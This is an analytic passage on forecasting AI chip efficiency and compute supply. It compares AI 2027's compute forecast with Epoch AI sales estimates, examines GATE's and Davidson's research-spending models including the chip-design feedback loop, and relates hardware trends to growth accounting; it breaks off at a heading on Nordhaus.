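Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used a similar hardware rate but reached a much more sceptical conclusion. They expected at most about a hundredfold improvement over 15 years, or 36% a year. They were sceptical about hardware because of its starting point. They put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and computers about 100,000 times behind it in cost and energy use, so a hundredfold improvement would still leave computers about 1,000 times behind.

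An AI system might need far less computation than a brain, though. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 80% odds that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 17% chance that the requirement is at least a thousand times lower than the brain's. They gave a 16% chance that AI could do a person's work for under $25 an hour, which is this step of their forecast.

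The rate makes little difference in the same reconstruction. Growth of 27% a year would lower the 17% to about 13%, and growth of 50% would raise it to about 22%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probability for this step by those for nine others to get 0.4%, so these changes would only move the final answer to between 0.3% and 0.6%. Disagreement with their conclusion therefore has to rest on the brain comparison or the other steps.

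### AI 2027's compute forecast

Romeo Dean wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027 in April 2025. It starts from the supply of chips instead of from budgets, and multiplies silicon area by performance density:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance density (H100 = 1) | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.40 |
| Silicon made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| New compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
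| Total compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The density row grows by about 1.35× a year until 2027. The trend would put that year's figure at 2.2, but Dean raised it to 2.4 because he expected AI companies to automate part of chip design and make more chips specialised for running models.

The 1.65× for chip output comes from bottlenecks in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and in the high-bandwidth memory itself. Dean expected capacity for each to double every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Processor wafers were not a constraint, since AI chips had used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023. Epoch AI later found that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks in 2025. After 2027, Dean expected wafers to run short and output growth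 to fall to about 1.25× a year.

### Which trend the 1.35× came from

Dean credits the 1.35× to Epoch AI's "historical trend" without naming the series. The closest match is the trend of 1.35× a year in speed per chip from Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study. Its *Machine Learning Trends* page still listed that trend in June 2024. The study's per-dollar trends were 1.32× and 1.39×.

If that is the source, Dean applied a rate for speed per chip to speed per unit of silicon. This was fairly safe while each GPU was a single die of limited size, but it isn't for Blackwell, which has two dies per GPU.

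Dean checked the rate against Nvidia's product plans, correctly accounting for chip area. He expected the Rubin GPU to be six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, with 2.4 times the silicon area. Density would therefore rise by a factor of 2.5 in three years, or 1.36× a year. But Rubin's speed was a projection, so the check shows only that 1.35× a year was plausible.

Epoch AI's sales estimates allow a better test, at least for Nvidia. Each Blackwell GPU counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents but has about twice the H100's silicon, so its compute density is only 1.26 times the H100's. The average density of Nvidia chips sold rose from 0.82 times the H100's in 2024 to 1.12 times in the first three quarters of 2025. This 36% increase almost exactly matches the assumed rate.

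About half of the rise came from a change in the product mix. The H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, fell from 24% of the silicon to 10%. Excluding the H20, density rose from 1.03 to 1.23, or 19%.

The rate then probably fell below the forecast. Nvidia's average density cannot exceed 1.26 until Rubin sells in quantity, but the forecast for 2026 is 1.64. Epoch AI noted in October that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

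### The forecast against chip sales

The forecast of total compute has held up better than the density row. Epoch AI has not published totals for the whole of 2026, so the last two rows extend its estimates at the recent growth rate:

| Millions of H100-equivalents | AI 2027 | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New in 2024 | 5 | 5.3 |
| New in 2025 | 11 | 13–14 |
| Total, end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
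| Total, end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| New in 2026 | 25 | 33–36 (extrapolated) |
| Total, end of 2026 | 40 | 53–56 (extrapolated) |

The recent growth rate comes from an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, who found that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth had been roughly 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They saw some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and might only reflect the wait for Rubin.

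An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from January 2026, was 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. It is higher than the later one because it includes the 2023 surge. Over three years, the earlier rate gives a 36-fold rise and the later rate a 16-fold rise, a bigger gap than any reasonable choice of hardware rate would produce over that time.

A separate check supports the extrapolation. About 12.7 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025. Epoch AI found that the total grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which implies 33 million by mid-2026. The forecast's 40 million is therefore probably too low as a count of chips sold by the end of 2026.

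Dean's forecast may be nearly right for chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that if chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The same delay would give about 42 million at the end of 2026. Dean's totals count chips produced, so sales are the better comparison, but an error of about 25% after nearly two years is small for a technology forecast.

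The forecast for individual companies was also close. Dean expected the leading AI company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used 386,000 at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later, with a midpoint of about 1 million.

The total is accurate because two errors partly cancel out. If density in 2026 is nearer 1.26 than 1.64, chipmakers must have produced much more silicon than Dean expected. At a density of 1.26, even 25 million H100-equivalents require about 20 million H100-sized chips instead of 16 million, and 34 million require about 27 million. These figures are rough because TPUs and other chips may have a different density. The extra silicon matters for later years because factories cannot expand at that pace for long.

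### When supply slows

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on the AI 2027 forecast and focuses on the slowdown in growth. It projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, whereas AI 2027 projected 435 gigawatts by 2030. In the new forecast, annual growth falls from 3.4× in the past to 2.2× now and 1.25× by 2031.

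The main constraint is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Europe 2031 assumes around 700 EUV machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips, the chips produced from 2026 onwards could use 780 to 870 gigawatts. If half their capacity went to AI, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, only slightly above the forecast. This share is an important assumption, because the limit would rise to at least 585 gigawatts if AI companies outbid phone makers and got three quarters of the capacity.

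These figures are for electricity, so converting them to compute means multiplying by energy efficiency. Power grows about 12-fold in the forecast. Over five years, efficiency growth of 27% a year would turn that into a 41-fold rise in compute, while 50% a year would make it 94-fold.

Neither number should come from a per-dollar trend. AI 2027's figures imply much slower progress per watt than per dollar. Dean expected Rubin to be only 1.81 times as energy-efficient as the H100, a gain of about 22% a year over three years. However, he used 1.35× for silicon and about 1.4× for dollars. At 22% a year, compute would rise 33-fold.

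### How much the rate matters

If efficiency grows by 1.27×, 1.35× or 1.5× a year, it rises 11-fold, 20-fold or 58-fold over ten years. That range leaves out the shocks that make forecasts from any single rate uncertain. It also exaggerates how much the choice of rate changes the forecast date at which compute reaches a given level, because growth in the input also raises compute.

The time needed for compute to grow by a factor M is

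T = ln M ÷ (ln h + ln q)

where h and q are the yearly growth factors for efficiency and output. For a 1,000-fold rise in new compute per year, the results in years are:

| Growth in chip output | Efficiency 1.27× | Efficiency 1.35× | Efficiency 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85× | 8.1 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 1.65× | 9.3 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| 1.25× | 14.9 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| None | 28.9 | 23.0 | 17.0 |

The top row matches Epoch AI's 2.5× a year if efficiency grows 1.35×. The next two use Dean's output growth before and after 2027.

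If output grows 1.65× a year, raising annual efficiency growth from 1.35× to 1.5× brings 1,000-fold total growth forward by one year. The same change brings it forward by 2.2 years if output grows 1.25× a year, and by six years if output doesn't grow. With efficiency growing 1.35× a year, it accounts for 37% of total growth (in logarithms) in the first case, 57% in the second and all of it in the third.

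For a forecast as short as AI 2027's, other assumptions matter more than the rate of efficiency growth. If new compute was 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and chip output grows 1.65× a year, new compute in 2027 would be 46 million H100-equivalents with annual efficiency growth of 1.27×, 55 million with 1.35× and 76 million with 1.5×. Raising output growth from 1.65× to 1.85× would add about as much as raising efficiency growth from 1.35× to 1.5×. Forecasters of the next three years should therefore spend most of their effort on factories, memory and budgets. For the 2030s, they need an accurate rate of efficiency growth, because growth in chip supply is likely to be slowest then.

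In a slowdown, growth in the total stock falls more gradually than growth in new production. Suppose Dean's forecast for 2027 comes true, and output then grows 1.25× a year and efficiency 1.35×. The compute added in 2028 would be 1.69× the amount added in 2027, but the stock would still about double, from 100 million to 200 million H100-equivalents. Applying 1.69× directly to the stock would give only 169 million.

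### Mismatched rates

Most mistakes in these forecasts come from multiplying an input by the wrong kind of efficiency. This used to make little difference to short forecasts, because the trends for speed and speed per dollar in Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* all lie between 32% and 39% a year.

Recent chips are less forgiving. The move from the H100 to the B200 gives four different gains, using Epoch AI's prices of $25,000 and $37,000 and rated power of 700 and 1,200 watts:

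| Measure | Gain, H100 to B200 | Input it belongs with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 2.5× | Number of GPUs |
| Speed per dollar | 1.7× | Spending on chips |
| Speed per watt | 1.5× | Power for chips |
| Speed per unit of silicon | 1.3× | Silicon area |

If chipmakers double the silicon they produce while switching from the older chip to the newer one, compute rises 2.5-fold. Multiplying the doubling in silicon by the gain per dollar gives 3.4-fold instead. Multiplying it by the gain per chip gives 5-fold, because this counts the second die twice, once as a faster GPU and again as extra silicon. AI 2027's forecast adjusts Rubin's sixfold gain for the chip's area. Without that adjustment, forecast growth in compute would have been 3.0× a year instead of 2.2×, or 27-fold instead of 11-fold over three years.

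Profit margins cause a different error, which affects only forecasts based on spending. An H100-equivalent of Google's TPU v6e costs about a quarter as much as one of Nvidia's B300, mainly because Broadcom's margin is lower than Nvidia's.

Suppose buyers raise the share of their money they spend on TPUs at that price from 10% to 50% over three years, and neither chip improves. Compute per dollar rises 90%, or 24% a year. Buyers get more computation, so a forecast for those three years should include the gain. But the gain ends once every buyer has switched, so it shouldn't be part of a permanent rate. Forecasts based on silicon or power should also leave it out, because cheaper chips don't increase a factory's wafer output or a data centre's electricity supply.

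Rounding can distort a forecast as much as a mismatch can. In Epoch AI's summary of its supercomputer data, performance grows 2.5× and cost doubles each year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives annual growth of 1.25× in performance per dollar, but the direct estimate from the same data is 1.36×. Over ten years, 1.25× a year produces a ninefold gain and 1.36× a 22-fold gain.

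## Models in which research spending sets the rate

A forecast with a fixed rate assumes that chipmakers will keep improving hardware at the same pace. In the past they kept up the pace partly by spending more on research each year. If research budgets stop growing, or start growing much faster, the rate of improvement should change. Some models therefore calculate the rate from research spending. The measured base rate still matters in these models, because growth responds so slowly to spending that the starting value affects the forecast for decades.

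### The rising cost of Moore's Law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known evidence that a steady rate needs growing effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, they found that doubling transistor density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The method rests on an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

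Transistor density grew at a log rate of about 35% a year for nearly half a century. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over that period while the growth rate stayed the same, so each researcher's contribution to growth must have fallen 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were in the early 1970s, density would have been doubling about every six weeks by the end of the period.

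Bloom and colleagues convert research spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by the wage of highly educated workers, so a pay rise does not count as extra research. They also found falling research productivity elsewhere. It fell about 5% a year for crop yields. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund applied the method outside the United States and reached a similar conclusion.

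Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary from an economics think tank, objects to the benchmark. It puts the rise in density since 1970 at 25 doublings, or about 32-million-fold. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, so it is unsurprising that it takes more people. The commentary argues that economists treat exponential growth as normal mainly because it is easy to write down. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point. They count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and say that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Forecasters of computing need percentage growth, so the finding still applies to them.

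Other economists had argued that research effort grows because there are more products to work on, while research productivity within each product stays constant. Bloom and colleagues tested this in narrow cases such as chip density and found that research productivity fell there too.

For AI chips, the study's weakest point is that it measures output by transistor density. This leaves out most of what chip designers have achieved, as Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains shows. Researchers' output would be much higher if measured by computation per dollar.

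### GATE's equation

*GATE* applies the same idea to hardware efficiency. Its equation has two parts:

- g = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ
- actual growth = g × (ln H_max − ln H) ÷ (ln H_max − ln H(0))

The fraction in the second line starts at 1 and falls to zero as efficiency approaches the ceiling. The growth rates are log rates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| H | Hardware efficiency, in FLOP per year per dollar | 10^18 at the start of 2025 |
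| H_max | Efficiency ceiling | 10^23 |
| I | World spending on hardware research | $100 billion a year at the start |
| g(0) | Base rate | 27.5% |
| λ | How strongly growth responds to research spending | 0.14 |
| φ | How much harder progress becomes as chips improve | 0.027 |
| λ/φ | Returns to hardware R&D | 5.2 |
| θ | Constant that makes g equal the base rate at the start | 0.024 |

Because λ is far below 1, extra money has little effect on growth. Doubling research spending raises g by 10%. A 100-fold rise, to $10 trillion a year or about 9% of world output, multiplies g by only 1.9. The exponent is this low partly because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and partly because some of the extra money raises the price of research instead of buying more of it.

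The evidence for 0.14 is thin. According to the model's documentation, Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4 for human work on Stockfish, a chess program, because it had the best data, and multiplied that by 0.35 to allow for prices. Chip research needs factories and test equipment that chess software doesn't, so the true exponent could be quite different. Users can set λ anywhere from 0.0625 to 1.

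The other exponent, φ, is small too. Each doubling of efficiency lowers g by about 2%, and a thousandfold improvement lowers it by 17%.

GATE's two published descriptions give different values for φ. The documentation lists λ as 0.14 and λ/φ as 5.2, which makes φ 0.027. The technical paper divides an unadjusted λ of 0.4 by 5.2 to get a φ of 0.077, but keeps λ at 0.14, so its returns to R&D, λ/φ, are actually 1.8 rather than 5.2. The documentation's version is more coherent, because 5.2 comes from data on research spending and 0.14 is the exponent for spending. The choice makes little difference over ten years. If research spending grows 17% a year and hardware is far from its ceiling, efficiency rises 20-fold with the lower φ and 16-fold with the higher one.

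The $100 billion is another rough figure. Epoch AI started with Intel's $17.5 billion research budget and assumed that about 100 companies do significant chip research, with the second largest spending half as much as Intel, the third a third as much, and so on. That adds up to about $90 billion. An error in this figure does not change the base rate, because θ adjusts to offset it.

The simulated growth rate can still differ from the base rate on the first day. GATE sets the research budget at the level that is best for consumers over the long run, and Epoch AI warns that the model's early investments can be quite different from real ones. If the simulated research budget started at $300 billion instead of $100 billion, g would start at 32% instead of 27.5%.

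### Where the 5.2 comes from

The estimate of the returns comes from Davidson (2023), in the *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI might go from doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it. Davidson defines the returns as the number of times computation per dollar doubles when cumulative research spending doubles. Cumulative spending is everything the industry has ever spent, after adjusting for inflation. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the returns:

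| Period | Returns | Growth in computation per dollar | Growth in cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |
| All hardware, 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| All hardware, 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| All hardware, 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |

The GPU growth rate comes from Epoch AI's data on 470 chips, and the spending data come from Bloom and colleagues, extended past 2015. Their results imply nearly the same ratio, since 35% growth in density divided by 6.8% growth in researchers is 5.1. This only weakly confirms the ratio, because both calculations use the same spending data.

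The definition matches GATE's equation when spending grows steadily. Away from the ceiling, the equation implies that H^φ grows in line with the running total of I^λ. If spending grows at rate n, that total eventually grows at λn, so H grows at λn/φ.

The table can also be used to test the approach. Suppose a forecaster in 2008 had known how research spending would grow over the next ten years. Using returns of 7.1 and research growth of 5.4%, the forecaster would have predicted growth of 38% a year, or a 46-fold gain. Extending the old trend of 61% a year would have given a gain of nearly 450-fold. The actual gain was about tenfold. The research model's forecast was much closer than the fixed-rate forecast, but it was still almost five times the actual gain.

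A different measured rate changes the estimated returns to research as well as the base rate. Epoch AI's purchase data for 2023 to 2025 gave growth of 49% a year, a log rate of 0.40. If GPUs had improved that fast throughout Davidson's period, the returns would be 7.4 instead of 5.2. A GATE user who raises the base rate to 0.40 would therefore also need to change λ/φ and recalculate the constant θ. Raising the base rate alone increases θ from 0.024 to 0.035, and then lowering φ to match the higher returns brings θ back to 0.025.

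The estimated returns to research should not rise if research grew faster as chips improved faster, and whether it did depends on which research is counted. Davidson counts research across the whole semiconductor industry, which spent about $70 billion a year. Research aimed specifically at AI chips was probably only a few billion dollars and growing much faster. Nvidia's research budget, for example, grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. If cumulative research on AI chips grew 20% a year while computation per dollar grew 28%, the returns would be only 1.4. Davidson argues that the narrow definition suits short forecasts, in which designers adapt existing manufacturing to AI, and that broader definitions suit long forecasts that depend on new kinds of computing.

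Research spending and chip performance both rose fairly smoothly, so their ratio can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without the extra money. If some of the improvement came from progress in other fields, the figure of 5.2 overstates what more chip research would achieve. Much the same problem of cause and effect makes Wright's law hard to test.

### Why the base rate matters for so long

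The equation gives a simple result for the long run. Taking logarithms of the formula for g, and differentiating, shows how quickly g itself grows when research spending grows at rate n and the ceiling is far away:

growth rate of g = λn − φg

If λn is larger than φg, growth speeds up. If it is smaller, growth slows down. It settles where the two are equal:

long-run g = (λ/φ) × n

The base rate does not appear in this formula. With returns of 5.2, research spending has to grow 5.3% a year to sustain hardware growth of 27.5%. If spending grows 17% a year, hardware growth eventually reaches 88%, and if spending stays constant, hardware growth eventually falls to zero.

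The adjustment is extremely slow, though, because λ and φ are both so small:

| Growth in research spending | g at the start | After 10 years | After 30 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 5.3% a year | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 17% a year | 27.5% | 32% | 42% | 88% |

In the bottom row, growth takes about 60 years to get halfway from its starting value to 88%, and by then hardware efficiency would have reached any plausible limit.

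Research spending would have to rise about 15-fold, all at once, to lift g from 0.275, the trend GATE uses, to 0.40, the growth rate in Epoch AI's recent purchase data. The choice between these base rates therefore changes g by as much as a $1.4 trillion increase in the annual research budget would.

### How the ceiling slows growth

The ceiling takes effect much sooner than the slow drift towards the long-run rate. GATE caps efficiency at 100,000 times its 2025 level, and its growth factor falls linearly with the logarithm of efficiency. Once chips are 316 times as efficient as in 2025, they are halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, and efficiency grows half as fast as it would without the ceiling.

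With constant research spending, and leaving out the small drag from φ, the equation has an exact solution. Let L be ln 100,000, or 11.5. After t years,

ln (H ÷ H(0)) = L × (1 − e^(−g(0) × t ÷ L))

A base rate of 0.275 gives a gain of about 11.5-fold in ten years, and a base rate of 0.40 gives 29-fold. Without the ceiling, the gains would be 15.6-fold and 55-fold. The ceiling reduces the gain more at the higher rate because faster progress brings chips closer to it.

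Over ten years, the ceiling affects the gain much less than the base rate does. At a base rate of 0.275, lowering the ceiling to 10^22, roughly its value for 16-bit arithmetic, reduces the gain from 11.5-fold to 10.8-fold. Lowering it to 10^21, the lowest value GATE accepts, reduces the gain to 9.7-fold. The ceiling matters more over thirty years, when the gain is 360-fold with the default ceiling, 230-fold with 10^22 and 120-fold with 10^21. The base rate still has the larger effect, since raising it to 0.40 under the default ceiling gives a gain of about 1,700-fold.

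Putting φ, the ceiling and research spending together gives these ten-year gains, with returns held at 5.2:

| Research spending | Base rate 0.275 | Base rate 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 11× | 26× |
| Grows 5.3% a year | 12× | 28× |
| Grows 17% a year | 14× | 36× |
| Jumps 100-fold at the start, then stays constant | 56× | 190× |

Ordinary differences in research growth barely change the forecast. Only an enormous jump in spending changes it more than the choice of base rate does, and the world economy could not easily spend $10 trillion a year on chip research.

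### AI that designs chips

AI could raise the amount of research without anyone spending $10 trillion on it. Better AI can do more of the chip design, which makes computation cheaper and allows developers to train still better AI. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe this loop alongside similar ones for software and investment. Forethought, a research organisation, calls it the chip-technology feedback loop.

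Davidson's takeoff model calculates the effect in two stages. In the first, governments and companies realise how valuable AI will be, and annual growth in hardware research spending rises from about 4% to 17%. Davidson chose 17% after looking at other rapid expansions, such as US defence research, which grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and the research budget of ASML, which makes chip-printing machines and grew that budget 17% a year from 2016 to 2021.

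With returns of 5.2 and research spending growing 17% a year, computation per dollar would double every nine or ten months. But the returns apply to cumulative spending, which responds slowly to changes in the annual budget. Suppose cumulative spending is 20 times the annual budget, so it grows 5% a year. If the annual budget then starts growing 17% a year, it nearly quadruples in eight years, but cumulative spending less than doubles, and its growth rate reaches only about 10.5%. Davidson therefore expects computation per dollar to keep doubling about every three years at first, then gradually faster. An immediate jump in the research budget would shorten the delay, though Davidson doubts that the field could use so much extra money productively.

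In the second stage, AI takes over research tasks. If it does half of them, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the work done. The gain could be larger because AI systems can do far more of their half than people did. How much larger depends on how well extra AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. In Open Philanthropy's summary of the model, the best guess for the whole economy is a twofold to eightfold gain when AI does half the tasks, and the same reasoning applies to research.

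With Davidson's best-guess settings, if AI doesn't help with research or production, it takes about 12 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. With its help, the transition takes about five years. Hardware research explains only part of the speedup, since AI also improves software and raises the output available to spend on training.

### How strong the loop is

GATE's equation can be used to test the hardware loop by itself. Suppose AI does all chip research, and a fixed budget pays for the computers it runs on. The amount of research then rises in proportion to hardware efficiency, so g is proportional to H^(λ−φ). Because λ is larger than φ, every improvement speeds up the next one, and growth would accelerate without limit if there were no ceiling.

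However, with the default ceiling and exponents, growth never rises more than 4% above the base rate. The gain from extra research is so small that the approaching ceiling soon cancels it.

But the default λ is probably too low for this case. It includes the 0.35 allowance for research becoming more expensive as budgets grow, which makes little sense when the added research comes from cheaper chips. With λ at 0.4 and returns still at 5.2, growth peaks at about four times the base rate after roughly 15 years. With the 16-bit ceiling, it peaks at 2.4 times the base rate. The case for a strong hardware loop therefore depends heavily on λ, and the main evidence for its value comes from a chess program.

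This calculation leaves out better software and larger computing budgets, which would increase the number of AI researchers and strengthen the loop. It also leaves out the time needed to build and install new chips, which would weaken the loop.

In GATE, AI speeds up hardware progress only by making the world richer, which pays for more research. With λ at 0.14, this effect must be modest. The model does not include AI researchers as a separate input, so a user who expects AI to do much of the research directly should raise λ.

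### Equipment, factories and limits

Chip research also needs equipment, which more AI researchers do not supply. Davidson's model reserves a fixed share of research tasks for equipment. In that case, even an unlimited number of AI systems as capable as people could raise hardware research only about 100-fold without more equipment. Davidson calls the 100-fold figure a wild guess. In GATE's equation, with λ at 0.4, a 100-fold rise in research would multiply g by 6.3. The limit is lower if testing new manufacturing processes takes up more of the work than Davidson assumes.

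Building chip factories adds a delay between research and new chips. Epoch AI cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. Davidson found estimates of two to five years. Some new designs can use existing production lines, so the delay is shorter for a better circuit layout than for a new manufacturing process. Davidson's model includes a lag between research and new chips but leaves out the time needed to deploy new AI systems.

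A short example shows how much such a delay matters. Suppose AI suddenly doubles the log growth rate of hardware efficiency from 0.30 to 0.60, but the improvements take two years to reach finished chips:

| Time since AI speeds up research | No speed-up | Speed-up after a two-year delay | Immediate speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.5× | 3.3× | 6.0× |
| 5 years | 4.5× | 11× | 20× |

If the change from partly capable to fully capable AI takes only three years, the median in Davidson's simulations, faster chip design adds about a third to hardware efficiency by the end. The effect on total computing power is smaller because chips already installed don't improve. AI 2027's forecast includes a similarly modest effect, about 9% in 2027.

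Over longer periods, physical limits become the main constraint. If research grows 17% a year, Davidson's returns imply an 88% growth rate for chip efficiency, which would use up GATE's whole 100,000-fold range in 13 years. Davidson's model, like GATE, reduces the returns as hardware nears its limits, so progress would slow well before then. Davidson did not study in detail how much further current chip technology can improve, and points out that a new kind of hardware might improve faster than today's chips.

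## From cheaper computation to economic growth

Predicting economic growth from a forecast of computation requires an estimate of what the computation is worth, which depends on how much income computing capital earns and how easily it can replace other inputs, especially people. Under the standard method, raising the rate of hardware improvement from 30% to 49% a year adds about a seventh of a percentage point to yearly economic growth. In a model where AI does people's jobs, the same change can make AI workers affordable several years sooner or only six months sooner.

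### Growth accounting for computing capital

Growth accounting divides an economy's growth among its inputs. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, used it to measure the effect of computers on the US economy. For any type of capital, the formula is

contribution to growth = income share × growth of the real capital stock

The income share of computers is the fraction of total income that they earn for their owners. If businesses buy computers until the last one only just pays for itself, this share also measures how much output rises when the stock of computers grows by 1%. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth left over after counting the contributions of capital and labour.

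In the early 1990s, the stock of computer hardware in US businesses grew about 17% a year and earned 1.4% of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly economic growth. From 1996 to 1999, it added about 0.6 points a year. Oliner and Sichel (1994) had not expected a big pickup, because computers seemed likely to remain a small part of the capital stock.

The rate of hardware improvement affects estimated economic growth through the quality-adjusted price index for computers. The faster that index falls, the faster the real stock of computers grows. Suppose computing capital earns 1% of income and the dollar value of the stock stays constant. If computation per dollar improves at a log rate of 0.26 (30% a year), computing capital adds 0.26 percentage points a year to economic growth. At a log rate of 0.40 (49% a year), it adds 0.40 points.

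The full effect is somewhat larger, because the income share also depends on the rate. Oliner and Sichel estimate the share as

income share = (r + δ − π) × value of the stock ÷ total income

where r is the real return on all capital, δ is depreciation and π is the yearly change in the asset's price relative to other prices, which is negative for computers. For personal computers in 1997, the bracket came to 4% + 30% + 34%. A computer had to earn 68% of its price in a year to be as good an investment as a building. With the same r and δ, raising the improvement rate from 0.26 to 0.40 raises the required return from 60% to 74%, and a 1% share becomes 1.23%. The gap between the two contributions then grows from 0.14 points to 0.23. Dale Jorgenson's *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* also treats the rate of price decline as a key part of the cost of capital, since rapidly falling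 prices encourage businesses to replace other equipment and labour with computers.

Other choices of method matter at least as much as the hardware rate. For the late 1990s, Karl Whelan estimated that computer hardware contributed more than 0.8 percentage points to growth, assuming that old computers stay fully productive until their owners scrap them. Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated 0.36, partly because they assumed that new computers take a year to become useful. Michael Kiley subtracted the cost of disruption when firms install computers, and estimated a negative contribution.

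Cheaper chips also raise productivity in the industries that make them. Oliner and Sichel inferred this gain from relative prices, so the price index affects their results twice. In the late 1990s, computer makers added 0.22 percentage points a year to US productivity growth and semiconductor makers added 0.41.

### Chip trends in recent work on AI

Some recent studies use chip data in growth calculations, but better chips usually explain only a small part of the result. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) converted the electricity used by US data centres into operating hours for each type of chip, then valued those hours at rental prices. The total for 2025 was $219 billion, or about 0.7% of US output, so the 1% share in the example is realistic.

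Computing power grew 214% in 2025 and spending on it grew 142%, which implies 30% more computation per dollar, or a log rate of 0.26. Korinek and McKelvey held each chip's rental price constant, so this gain comes entirely from the move to newer chips. If computing was as productive as its rental price implies, it contributed roughly 0.6 percentage points to US growth that year by the standard formula. Better chips account for about 0.13 points of this, and would account for about 0.2 if computation per dollar had grown at a log rate of 0.40.

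Korinek and McKelvey then adjust for the quality of what AI produces. The price of a token from a model of fixed ability fell 97% a year, or 94% after allowing for longer answers, so each year a dollar bought 16 times as much as the year before. Measured in logarithms, a 30% improvement in chips is less than a tenth of that gain. Token prices already reflect cheaper chips, so a different hardware trend would not change this adjustment. For training, however, they multiply physical computation by an estimate of algorithmic progress, so faster hardware improvement raises the result.

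In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) also price the services of AI models instead of the chips, because many gains come from hardware and software working together. They point out that national accounts can understate AI capital's share of income in the industries that use it. When a business rents AI through the cloud, the accounts usually record the fee as an ordinary purchase, like stationery, and not as payment for the use of capital.

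Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise two studies of generative AI and productivity that examine GPU trends for ignoring tensor cores. The omission would have a modest effect on a growth-accounting estimate. The 24% yearly fall in price that Baily and colleagues found is a log rate of 0.27, while Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend for 16-bit speed per dollar is 0.34. At a 1% share, the gap between these rates changes estimated growth by 0.07 percentage points.

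### Whether computing's share rises or falls

These calculations hold the income share fixed, which becomes unrealistic as computation gets much cheaper. Bontadini and colleagues use a standard equation for how it changes:

ln (computing's share ÷ labour's share) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln (wage ÷ rental price of computing)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly businesses switch from labour to computing as computing gets cheaper. If σ is above 1, they increase their use of computing enough to more than offset the lower price, so computing's share of costs rises. If σ is below 1, its share falls, because extra computing adds little without more of the other inputs.

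In the next table, computing starts with a 1% share of income and labour receives the rest. The price of computing then falls by a factor of 100 relative to wages, at a log rate of 0.40.

| Elasticity σ | Contribution to growth at the start | Share after the 100-fold fall | Contribution then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32 points | 0.4% | 0.13 points |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1% | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 3.1% | 1.5 |

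The 100-fold fall takes 11.5 years at a log rate of 0.40 and 17.7 years at 0.26. Faster hardware improvement therefore makes the change happen sooner, but the elasticity determines whether computing becomes more or less important.

The history of semiconductors fits an elasticity near 1. Korinek and McKelvey point out that the industry's real output grew enormously while its share of the economy stayed modest and fairly stable. Spending on AI computing has recently grown much faster than the economy, but this is weak evidence of a higher elasticity, since companies are building data centres to meet demand they expect later.

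### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

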